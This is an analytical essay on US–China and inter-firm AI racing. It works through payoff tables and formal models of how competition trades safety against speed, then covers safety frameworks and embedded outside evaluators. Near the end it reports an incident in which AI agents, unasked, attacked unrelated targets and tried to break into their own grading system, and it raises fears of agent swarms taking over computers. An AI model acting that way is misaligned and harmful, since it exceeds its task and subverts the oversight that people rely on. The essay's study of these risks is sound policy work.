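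Leads in some technologies have lasted much longer. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their advantage in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades. Both technologies depend on factories and on practical skills that are hard to write down, while research ideas spread through papers, products and departing employees. Chips and power plants may therefore protect an AI leader's position for longer than being first with a new training method.

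Copying limits how far ahead a country can get in time, but not necessarily in capability. Suppose a rival always matches the leader's models after four months. If AI capability, measured by the amount of useful work it can do, doubles every year, the leader's models are about 1.3 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 16 times as capable. Faster progress could therefore give the leader a larger advantage, but the rival would also reach any given level of capability sooner, including dangerous levels.

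### Whether the rival would race anyway

The argument for racing depends heavily on the premise that the rival will race regardless, because most of the danger would then exist whatever one's own country did. *Against racing to AGI* examines this argument with payoff tables for two countries, in which the numbers only rank the outcomes by a country's preference. The paper starts with the case for racing, then lowers the payoff from a mutual race to reflect its risks, and finally lowers the payoff from racing alone because a decisive advantage is uncertain.

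| Outcome for one country | Case for racing | With the added risks | With doubts about a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two versions, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last version, a country that is sure its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

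Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends on two claims. They argue that a country's own choice affects its rival's, and that cooperation has extra benefits, such as joint safety research. Suppose the payoff numbers are exact. If cooperation raised the payoff when neither side races from 3 to 4, restraint would be the better choice for a country that thought its rival more than 50% likely to hold back. Without that bonus, if the rival has a 20% chance of holding back when the country races, restraint is better only if it raises that chance above about 47%.

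A country that holds back could also threaten to interfere with a rival that doesn't. *Against racing to AGI* discusses a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each major power would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. The threat might slow everyone down for a while. But better algorithms would eventually let developers train dangerous models without large, visible data centers. A government might also bomb an ordinary data center that it mistook for a superintelligence project.

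### How talk of a race can create one

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that race rhetoric could do harm even if no race existed. It could make governments less willing to talk to one another, tempt them to neglect safety, and persuade them to start a race. Arbel and Tokson explain this through the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to another, so each side's investment gives the other a reason to invest more.

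Reactions to Amodei's pacing proposal fit this pattern. Within days, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media called it a US strategy to contain China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

It is hard to show that words alone made either country speed up. US restrictions on chip sales, which began in October 2022, gave China a practical reason to build its own chip industry whatever American politicians said. China's government had already published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

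The rhetoric's effect on American lawmaking is easier to see. Arbel and Tokson describe how lobbyists cited the race with China to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Companies that want fewer rules for commercial reasons can present regulation as a threat to national security. Critics can object to this without proving that China is harmless. Arbel and Tokson want governments to weigh costs and benefits when they regulate AI, as they do with medicines and cars, industries in which countries also compete.

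### What China seems to want

China's government talks about AI very differently from Bessent. In May 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together on developing and governing the technology. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported his remarks in *美财长大放厥词* (2026). Open Magazine likewise reports that China promotes cooperation and rejects the idea that AI governance is a contest China must be kept from winning.

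Statements like these are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to cooperate. Bessent made this point in June 2026, when he said China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. China's domestic policy is better evidence. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. It calls for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government staking everything on reaching superintelligence first would probably set different targets.

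*Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. The paper itself argued that no country was racing at the time. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers moved freely between leading companies and countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many of their best models.

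Chinese companies may have different aims from their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. The Cairo Review describes China's leading developers as civilian firms with few or no military links, which suggests commercial competition more than a state weapons program. But a military can use a model that civilians built, as the US military does. Some Chinese companies also try hard to keep up with American ones, as the distillation campaigns show, though any business with a stronger competitor would have reason to do so.

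China responds forcefully when it feels threatened. In June 2026, it restricted exports to ten US organizations, including two rare-earth producers. It also barred 46 US companies from government contracts after the Pentagon listed Chinese technology companies as linked to the military.

The public evidence suggests that China wants to use AI widely, depend less on American technology and nearly match the most advanced AI systems. It doesn't show a national effort to reach AGI first at any cost. But a secret program might leave few public traces, and China's leaders could change course if they came to believe Aschenbrenner's account of what is at stake.

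### Weighing a rival's lead against an accident

Even if China would race, the United States should race only if a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger added by racing. Suppose racing cut the chance of Chinese domination from 20% to 10% but raised the chance of a catastrophic accident from 5% to 10%. Racing would be worthwhile if domination were more than half as bad as the catastrophe. Many people would think authoritarian rule over the world at least half as bad as a disaster that killed 100 million people, but fewer would think it half as bad as human extinction. Researchers at the leading companies take the risk of extinction seriously. Curi and colleagues reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

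Both estimates also depend on how powerful AI will become. The more powerful someone expects it to be, the more reason they have to fear both an accident and a Chinese lead. It would be inconsistent to assume superintelligence when estimating the benefit of winning but ordinary software when estimating the danger.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing underestimate the danger because they think mostly about AI that escapes control. Even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment, obedient AI could still help a small group seize power or prompt a rival to start a preventive war.

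The comparison also depends on whose interests count. An American official might reasonably prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance. But people elsewhere would share the harm from any accident, so the argument would persuade them only if American dominance were much better for the world as a whole.

### The best reply to the critics

Supporters of racing can accept much of this criticism. A lead can matter without a finish line, as it does in most military competition, and Arbel and Tokson themselves think an American lead is worth having. They are confident that rivals will catch up, but they base this mainly on a period when people did most AI research. That period may be ending, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern".

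The critics' evidence about China describes its past conduct, which is a weaker guide to its future choices. China might show little interest in racing to AGI until its leaders saw proof that superintelligence was possible, and then put enormous resources into the race. By then, a country that had given up its lead might be unable to get it back. This makes American restraint risky unless the United States can check what China is doing or is far enough ahead to respond.

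This reply is a stronger case for protecting a lead than for maximum speed. Securing models against theft and restricting chip sales can widen the gap without requiring developers to skip safety tests, although they may make China more suspicious. A wider gap would give the United States time to pause when tests revealed a problem, but the country would not use that time if it followed Bessent's rule that it can never pause.

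## The case that racing lowers safety

Critics of Bessent's rule think racing itself is a large part of the danger. Safety work takes researchers, chips and time that a developer could use to make its models more capable, so a developer that fears losing has a reason to do less of it. Its rivals have the same reason, so they may all take more risk than any of them would like.

Researchers have used mathematical models to estimate how much safety competitors would give up in a race, and what would stop them from doing so. The models can't measure the real danger from AI, because researchers choose the inputs. They are more useful for identifying which conditions make a race dangerous.

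### How careful a leader can afford to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Their model uses four quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- x is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
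- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its capability x minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

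Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by D. If the leader's safety level is s, the rival can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − D. It would then have about an s − D chance of success, so undercutting the leader is worth s − D. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the rival values that success at 1 − e. The rival is indifferent between undercutting and losing when

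s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e.

If the leader were any more careful than this, the rival would do better by undercutting it. The leader's safety level is therefore D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried a level of 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of success to losing, which would get it nothing. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead leaves room for safety work, but it also means that a rival makes the leader less careful by catching up.

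Enmity depends on how bad a disaster would be, as well as on how hostile the competitors are. If winning has a value of 100, losing has a value of 0 and a disaster has a value of −L, then enmity e equals 100/(100 + L). Enmity is 0.5 when L is 100 and 0.1 when L is 900, and in the second case a lead of 0.1 is enough for full precautions. Two bitter enemies could therefore be as cautious as friends if both thought a disaster would be far worse than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning safely, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to stop developing superintelligence.

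### More rivals and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). When µ is 2, the gap averages 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, t, its chance of winning rises by t/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But there is a 1/n chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case its chance of disaster rises by t. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

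Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

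The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because no team can find out that it is weak or that the race is close. The other patterns have exceptions. Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because only the weaker teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

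The warning about information depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck by varying how decisive the race was, meaning how much a small lead in performance improved a country's chance of winning. Learning about a rival's capability can reveal that the race is close, which makes both countries cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart, which makes them compete less. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that unless the race is highly decisive, the second effect is stronger and public information is safer than private information, the opposite of what the table shows.

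They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. This is worrying for AI because a company in fourth place can still release a dangerous model. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a country that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

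### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A developer's main choice is often how to divide its money, chips and staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

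A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals the share of its own resources spent on safety. Winning safely is worth 100, losing without a disaster is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −100 to every firm. With n equal firms, each does best to spend 2n/(3n − 1) of its resources on safety, a share that falls as n grows.

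| Firms | Share spent on safety | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff for a firm that quits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 73% | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 6 | 71% | 29% | −18 | −29 |

A single firm would spend everything on safety, because it has no rival to beat. By cutting safety, one of two evenly matched firms can raise its chance of winning by at most a half, while one of six can raise it by up to five-sixths. A firm with more rivals also has less reason to worry about its own carelessness, because that carelessness causes a disaster only if the firm wins, which is less likely.

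Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a much larger effect in a model where each additional lab brings its own computing power. Two racing labs put 11% of their compute into making their AI more capable, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other values to fit it. The numbers are useful for comparing cases, but they are not forecasts.

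These results conflict with the case for having many suppliers, since mergers would reduce the pressure to cut safety. The models leave out the power the remaining companies would gain.

### Why firms might race for something they expect to hurt them

When the example has four or more firms, each expects to end up worse off than if nobody built AGI. A firm that quits alone does even worse, because the others carry on and it would suffer in any disaster they caused. With four firms, a firm loses 9 on average if it stays in the race and 27 if it quits.

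Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms expect to gain from AGI until the number of firms passes a critical point, after which they expect to lose but still race. Wioletta Dziuda explained the firms' reasoning in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. It could also explain why they ask for rules that would bind the whole industry, though a company might also want such rules to keep out newcomers.

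Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which firms deploy AGI despite a negative expected value. The region grows as the potential harm from a disaster increases, because a larger shared loss lowers the expected value of deployment without giving either firm a reason to hold back. Making firms liable for disasters they cause could eliminate the region, as could sharing the prize. Liability has less effect if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, which Anthropic's warning about insurance suggests might happen.

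The argument assumes that quitting barely changes the danger. That may be true for a small company, but if one of two leading companies left the race, the other would have no close rival and could take more care. In the example, the remaining firm would spend everything on safety once it had time to adjust, and the firm that quit would lose nothing. Racing at a loss is therefore easier to explain among many developers than between two.

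### When more resources make firms safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that limiting firms' chips or money to slow a dangerous race can backfire. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. The effect on safety reverses at the same critical number of firms at which they begin to expect a loss.

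A likely explanation is that extra resources bring the end of the race closer. If firms expect to gain from AGI, even those that are not ahead stand to benefit, so they have less reason to gamble on finishing first and can put more of the extra money into safety. If firms expect to lose from AGI, a faster race brings that loss closer, and they can benefit only by winning.

The earlier example shows this effect if AGI takes time to arrive and firms discount the future by 5% a year. Suppose AGI would have a 20% chance of arriving each year if all the firms' resources went to speed. Doubling every firm's resources then lowers the chance of disaster from 23.2% to 22.4% with two firms, leaves it at 25% with three, and raises it from 26.9% to 27.7% with six. These changes are small, and a real policy would depend on details that the example leaves out. Still, a government that restricted chips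 without knowing whether the number of firms was above or below the critical number could make AI more dangerous.

One firm's caution may also influence the others. According to the University of Chicago account, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. But Gan found that when labs are moving at similar speeds, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the winner's prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps whoever wins. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four labs, more than eight times. If it is smaller, the others speed up.

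### When two firms can keep to a safe pace

In the models so far, each firm chooses only once. In practice, a developer can watch its rival and change its mind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can do this at any time, and safety research advances steadily. There is no risk of disaster as long as the most capable AI system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms are in danger, and the risk may grow as the system gets further ahead of the research.

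The model uses five rates:

- g is the speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can improve its models.
- α is how fast a firm's profit grows because of its own racing.
- β is how fast its profit shrinks because of its rival's racing. It is smaller than α.
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits.
- λ is the yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe limit.

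A profit that grows at a steady rate is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate) times its current yearly level. Suppose both firms start level, exactly at the safe limit. If they pace themselves, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk. Pacing is therefore worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β. But a disaster would end all profits, so a constant risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Racing is worth

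R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − g(α − β) is no greater than r + λ − (α − β). This simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. With g at 0.6, α at 20% and β at 10%, they give up 4% a year. If r is 15%, pacing is worth 11.1 times current yearly profits. Racing is worth only 9.1 times current yearly profits if the risk is 6%, but 14.3 times if the risk is 2%.

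When the risk grows as capability pulls ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing as valuable as it is under the changing risk. The comparison then works the same way.

### Why firms may race even when both prefer to pace

Knowing which outcome the firms prefer is not enough to predict what they will do. An outcome lasts only if neither firm can gain by changing course alone, which economists call an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges of risk are:

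| Effective hazard | In the example | Which behavior can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Under 4% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 4% to 8% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Over 8% a year | Only pacing |

At the lower cutoff, both firms start to prefer pacing. Below it, either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing by going at full speed, whatever its rival does, so a promise to pace would not last.

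The upper cutoff is the level of risk above which it is worthwhile for a leader to slow down even if its rival keeps racing. By slowing to the speed of safety progress, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. It would get (1 − g)β of that back only if the rival slowed too and stopped taking business from it, so the risk has to be higher to justify slowing down alone than slowing down together.

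Between the cutoffs, firms are in something like an assurance game, and each will race if it expects the other to. In a simulation by Fudenberg and Koh, a small leader that slowed down in this range while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start. Trust matters most in this range, whereas below the lower cutoff even firms that trusted each other would race.

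In this model, the risk depends on the most capable AI system, so only the leader's restraint reduces it. A firm that is behind can race to catch up without adding to the risk. Restraint also has to start early enough. If capability is already far beyond the safe limit, the leader keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and waiting would be dangerous in the meantime.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 4% and 8% to 2% and 4%, because firms give up less by staying within the limit. Gan's result was less hopeful because the labs responded to better safety research by speeding up. Making safety research 25% more productive would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but with the labs moving faster it fell only to 66%. Every advance in Gan's model carries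 some risk, so making advances safer also makes hurrying more attractive.

### Why secret models make restraint harder

Companies use and improve models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay of L years between building a model and deploying it, during which a rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but the cheater keeps the lead.

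Pacing can survive a long delay if the danger is well above the lower cutoff, and only a short one if it is close to the cutoff. With the same growth and discount rates as before, and a constant risk beyond the safe limit, the longest delay that still allows pacing is:

| Yearly risk when racing | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 4.1% | About 3 months |
| 4.5% | About 17 months |
| 6% | About 7 years |

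*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which firms cannot restart once they stop. In the model, firms push further when information about their rivals arrives more slowly. If they trust each other too little, the race always ends in disaster. If their trust is above a second, higher cutoff, they can keep pacing themselves however late the information arrives. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their internal models, since a rival that can see cheating early can respond before the cheater has gained much.

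This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only make a team more afraid of losing. When firms can respond to each other over time, information also discourages cheating. AI companies are closer to this second situation, since they release new models every few months and can change their plans.

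A safety warning can reveal a company's progress to its rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders fix the flaws, but it also showed rivals what the model could do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that must decide whether to publish evidence of a dangerous capability. In the model, a warning sometimes makes a rival speed up if the evidence is a strong enough sign that the lab is ahead. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

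Paying labs to report dangers would produce more warnings, but it could also make each warning more likely to speed up a rival. Over part of the range that Ding studied, doubling a lab's benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one speeds up the rival, so warnings speed up the rival four times as often. Without outside rewards, a lab that warns only to prevent a shared accident will do so only when it expects the warning to reduce the overall risk. Ding concludes that such voluntary warnings make accidents less likely even though they sometimes speed up rivals.

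It is hard to tell how often this happens. OpenAI expanded access to its cybersecurity program soon after Anthropic's announcement, but public records don't show whether the announcement was the cause. There is better evidence that companies respond to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI has said it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

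Sharing discoveries has a different effect from revealing how advanced a company is. Gan found that if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab's models, so each would take into account all the danger its research added. Real open releases fall well short of this because they usually come late and leave out some of the research, and rivals abroad can use them too.

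### If second place is worth something

Both *Racing to the Precipice* and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* assume that finishing first brings a reward. Labs have less reason to take risks to win if a runner-up also does well. Gan tested this by varying how much arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. In his main case, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

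| Three labs | Months from the first milestone to the last | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, main case | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, with an early arrival counting half as much | 29 | 49% |
| Racing, with no prize for arriving early | 55 | 12% |
| One common pace, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| One common pace, with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The milestones are AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and AI that is better than human experts in every scientific field. Even without a prize for speed, labs go faster than they would if they set their pace jointly, because each counts only its own share of the harm it might cause. If each lab counted all of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. The prize and the uncounted harm make each other's effects worse, so removing either one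 lowers the chance of catastrophe a great deal.

Gan's slowest cases are probably too slow to be realistic. The labs in his model lose no sales by waiting and discount the future by only 3% a year, so they would agree to spend 0.06% of their compute on improving capabilities. Waiting would cost companies with investors to repay much more. The limit of 12 months is more realistic, and it still reduces the risk considerably in his model.

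Companies could also agree in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to include each firm's pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. It finds conditions under which firms would choose to join and would then take full precautions. Suppose there are two teams, the lead is 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the winner pays its rival a quarter of the prize, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If the winner pays about 44%, the leader can take full precautions.

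In today's market, companies hold the lead only briefly and several earn large revenues, so second place is worth a lot. The assumption of a single winner fits better if AI takes over AI research and small leads start to grow. The pressure to cut safety could therefore increase just as the systems become more dangerous.

### If developers misjudge the risk

In these models, competitors know how dangerous racing is and agree about it, but real developers don't. Suppose the true risk in the pacing example is 6% a year, but both firms believe it is 3%. They think racing is worth 12.5 times their current profits and pacing only 11.1 times, so they race. At the true risk, racing is worth only 9.1 times their current profits. Better communication between the firms wouldn't help, since they would agree to race.

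Exaggerating the danger also does harm. If the true risk is 2% but firms believe it is 6%, they may slow down and give up more than a fifth of the value they could have had. Their customers would then wait longer for better AI.

Disagreement is a problem even if most developers judge the risk correctly. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking the risk is low enough to race. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. One mistaken developer may lead the others to race too.

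An overconfident rival can also make a well-informed leader less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1, and the rival overestimates its own chance of avoiding disaster by 0.1, the rival is tempted to undercut any leader whose safety level is above 0.1. The leader then has to cut its safety level from 0.2 to 0.1 to stay ahead.

### If safety work doesn't slow developers down

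The case against racing is weakest where safety and speed don't conflict. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, every team would choose complete safety if precautions didn't lower its score. Some precautions clearly slow a team down, such as delaying a release to finish testing. Others, such as using safety research that someone else has published, may cause very little delay.

Requiring more safety work helps less if companies can make up the lost speed elsewhere. In Gan's model, labs normally use 5% of their compute for safety. Raising this to 25% for every lab cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would have fallen further if the labs had not also raised the share they used for capabilities from 50% to 75%, which left no compute for customers. A real company needs revenue from customers, so it could not go that far.

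The case for going slower also depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra time. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge doesn't build up over time, slowing down only prolongs the period in which dangerous systems are in use. Neither racing labs nor labs following a common rule would then choose to slow down. Kreps's argument for getting through the dangerous period quickly is similar, and would be a good one if safety research stood still.

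Some safety work also makes a product better. A bank wants a model that follows its instructions and doesn't leak its data, so a developer that provides one may gain customers without losing much time. But customers have less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

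## The case for competing on safety, and what companies have done

An AI developer needs customers, researchers, good press and the trust of regulators. The most hopeful view of AI competition is that these needs can start a race to the top, in which companies keep raising their safety standards because staff, customers or regulators reward the more careful competitor. Anthropic has based its strategy on this view. Since 2023, rivals have copied some of Anthropic's precautions, but companies have also loosened commitments and released models before publishing safety reports on them.

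### How a careful company could pull its rivals up

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three ways a careful company at the frontier could make its rivals safer. It can publish safety techniques that others adopt. Its good practices can attract the best recruits, which pushes other companies to match those practices. It can also help the public oversee the whole industry by publishing detailed analyses of risk. The company shows that a practice is feasible, and market-like forces then spread it. Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

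Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

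An example with invented numbers shows when competing on safety could work. Suppose a safety practice costs a company 5 a year. If only one of two companies adopts it, that company gains recruits worth 8 and its rival loses the same amount. If both adopt it, or neither does, no recruits move.

| One company's payoff | Its rival adopts the practice | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts the practice | −5 | 3 |
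| It does not | −8 | 0 |

Each company does better by adopting the practice, whatever its rival does. Both end up paying 5 and neither gains an advantage in recruiting, so this is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies, but one that benefits the public. If the practice cost 10 instead, neither company would adopt it. A company would lose 2 by adopting it alone, and if its rival had already adopted it, the company would lose 10 by doing the same but only 8 by falling behind.

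Concern for their reputations should therefore lead companies to copy each other's precautions when these are easy to adopt and easy to see. It should have much less effect on precautions that require a big sacrifice, such as giving up a lead, or on details that recruits and reporters never learn about.

The evidence for the recruiting effect is weak, because it comes from Amodei, who names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is real and usually good. But he worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever they think the company values, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits.

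### How safety frameworks spread

The safety framework is the clearest example of a practice that spread. It is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic released its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

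OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. According to GovAI, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Competition for recruits and customers is only one possible reason companies adopted safety frameworks. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was also promoting such frameworks, and the Seoul promise came out of diplomacy. This history supports Amodei's claim about feasibility better than his claim about recruiting. Once several companies had frameworks, lawmakers could require them without inventing a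 new system.

The frameworks were also easy to adopt. Writing one takes staff time, but the greater burden comes only if a model reaches a level for which the safeguards aren't ready. Rivals could therefore match Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 without slowing down.

Laws can keep a practice going after companies stop being rewarded for it, because they impose similar costs on every company they cover. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the industry as a whole had stalled broad regulation for years. He argued that the race might not have escalated if AI companies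 had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### The Hugging Face incident and the promise of outside evaluators

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. He wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

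Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside tests could not have caught the problem in the Hugging Face incident. Until recently, outside evaluators often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, and the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also points out that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and that testing the finished model reveals little about those procedures.

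In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded in the company ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The same weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's.

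Political pressure worked in the same direction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic started first. In October 2026, it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

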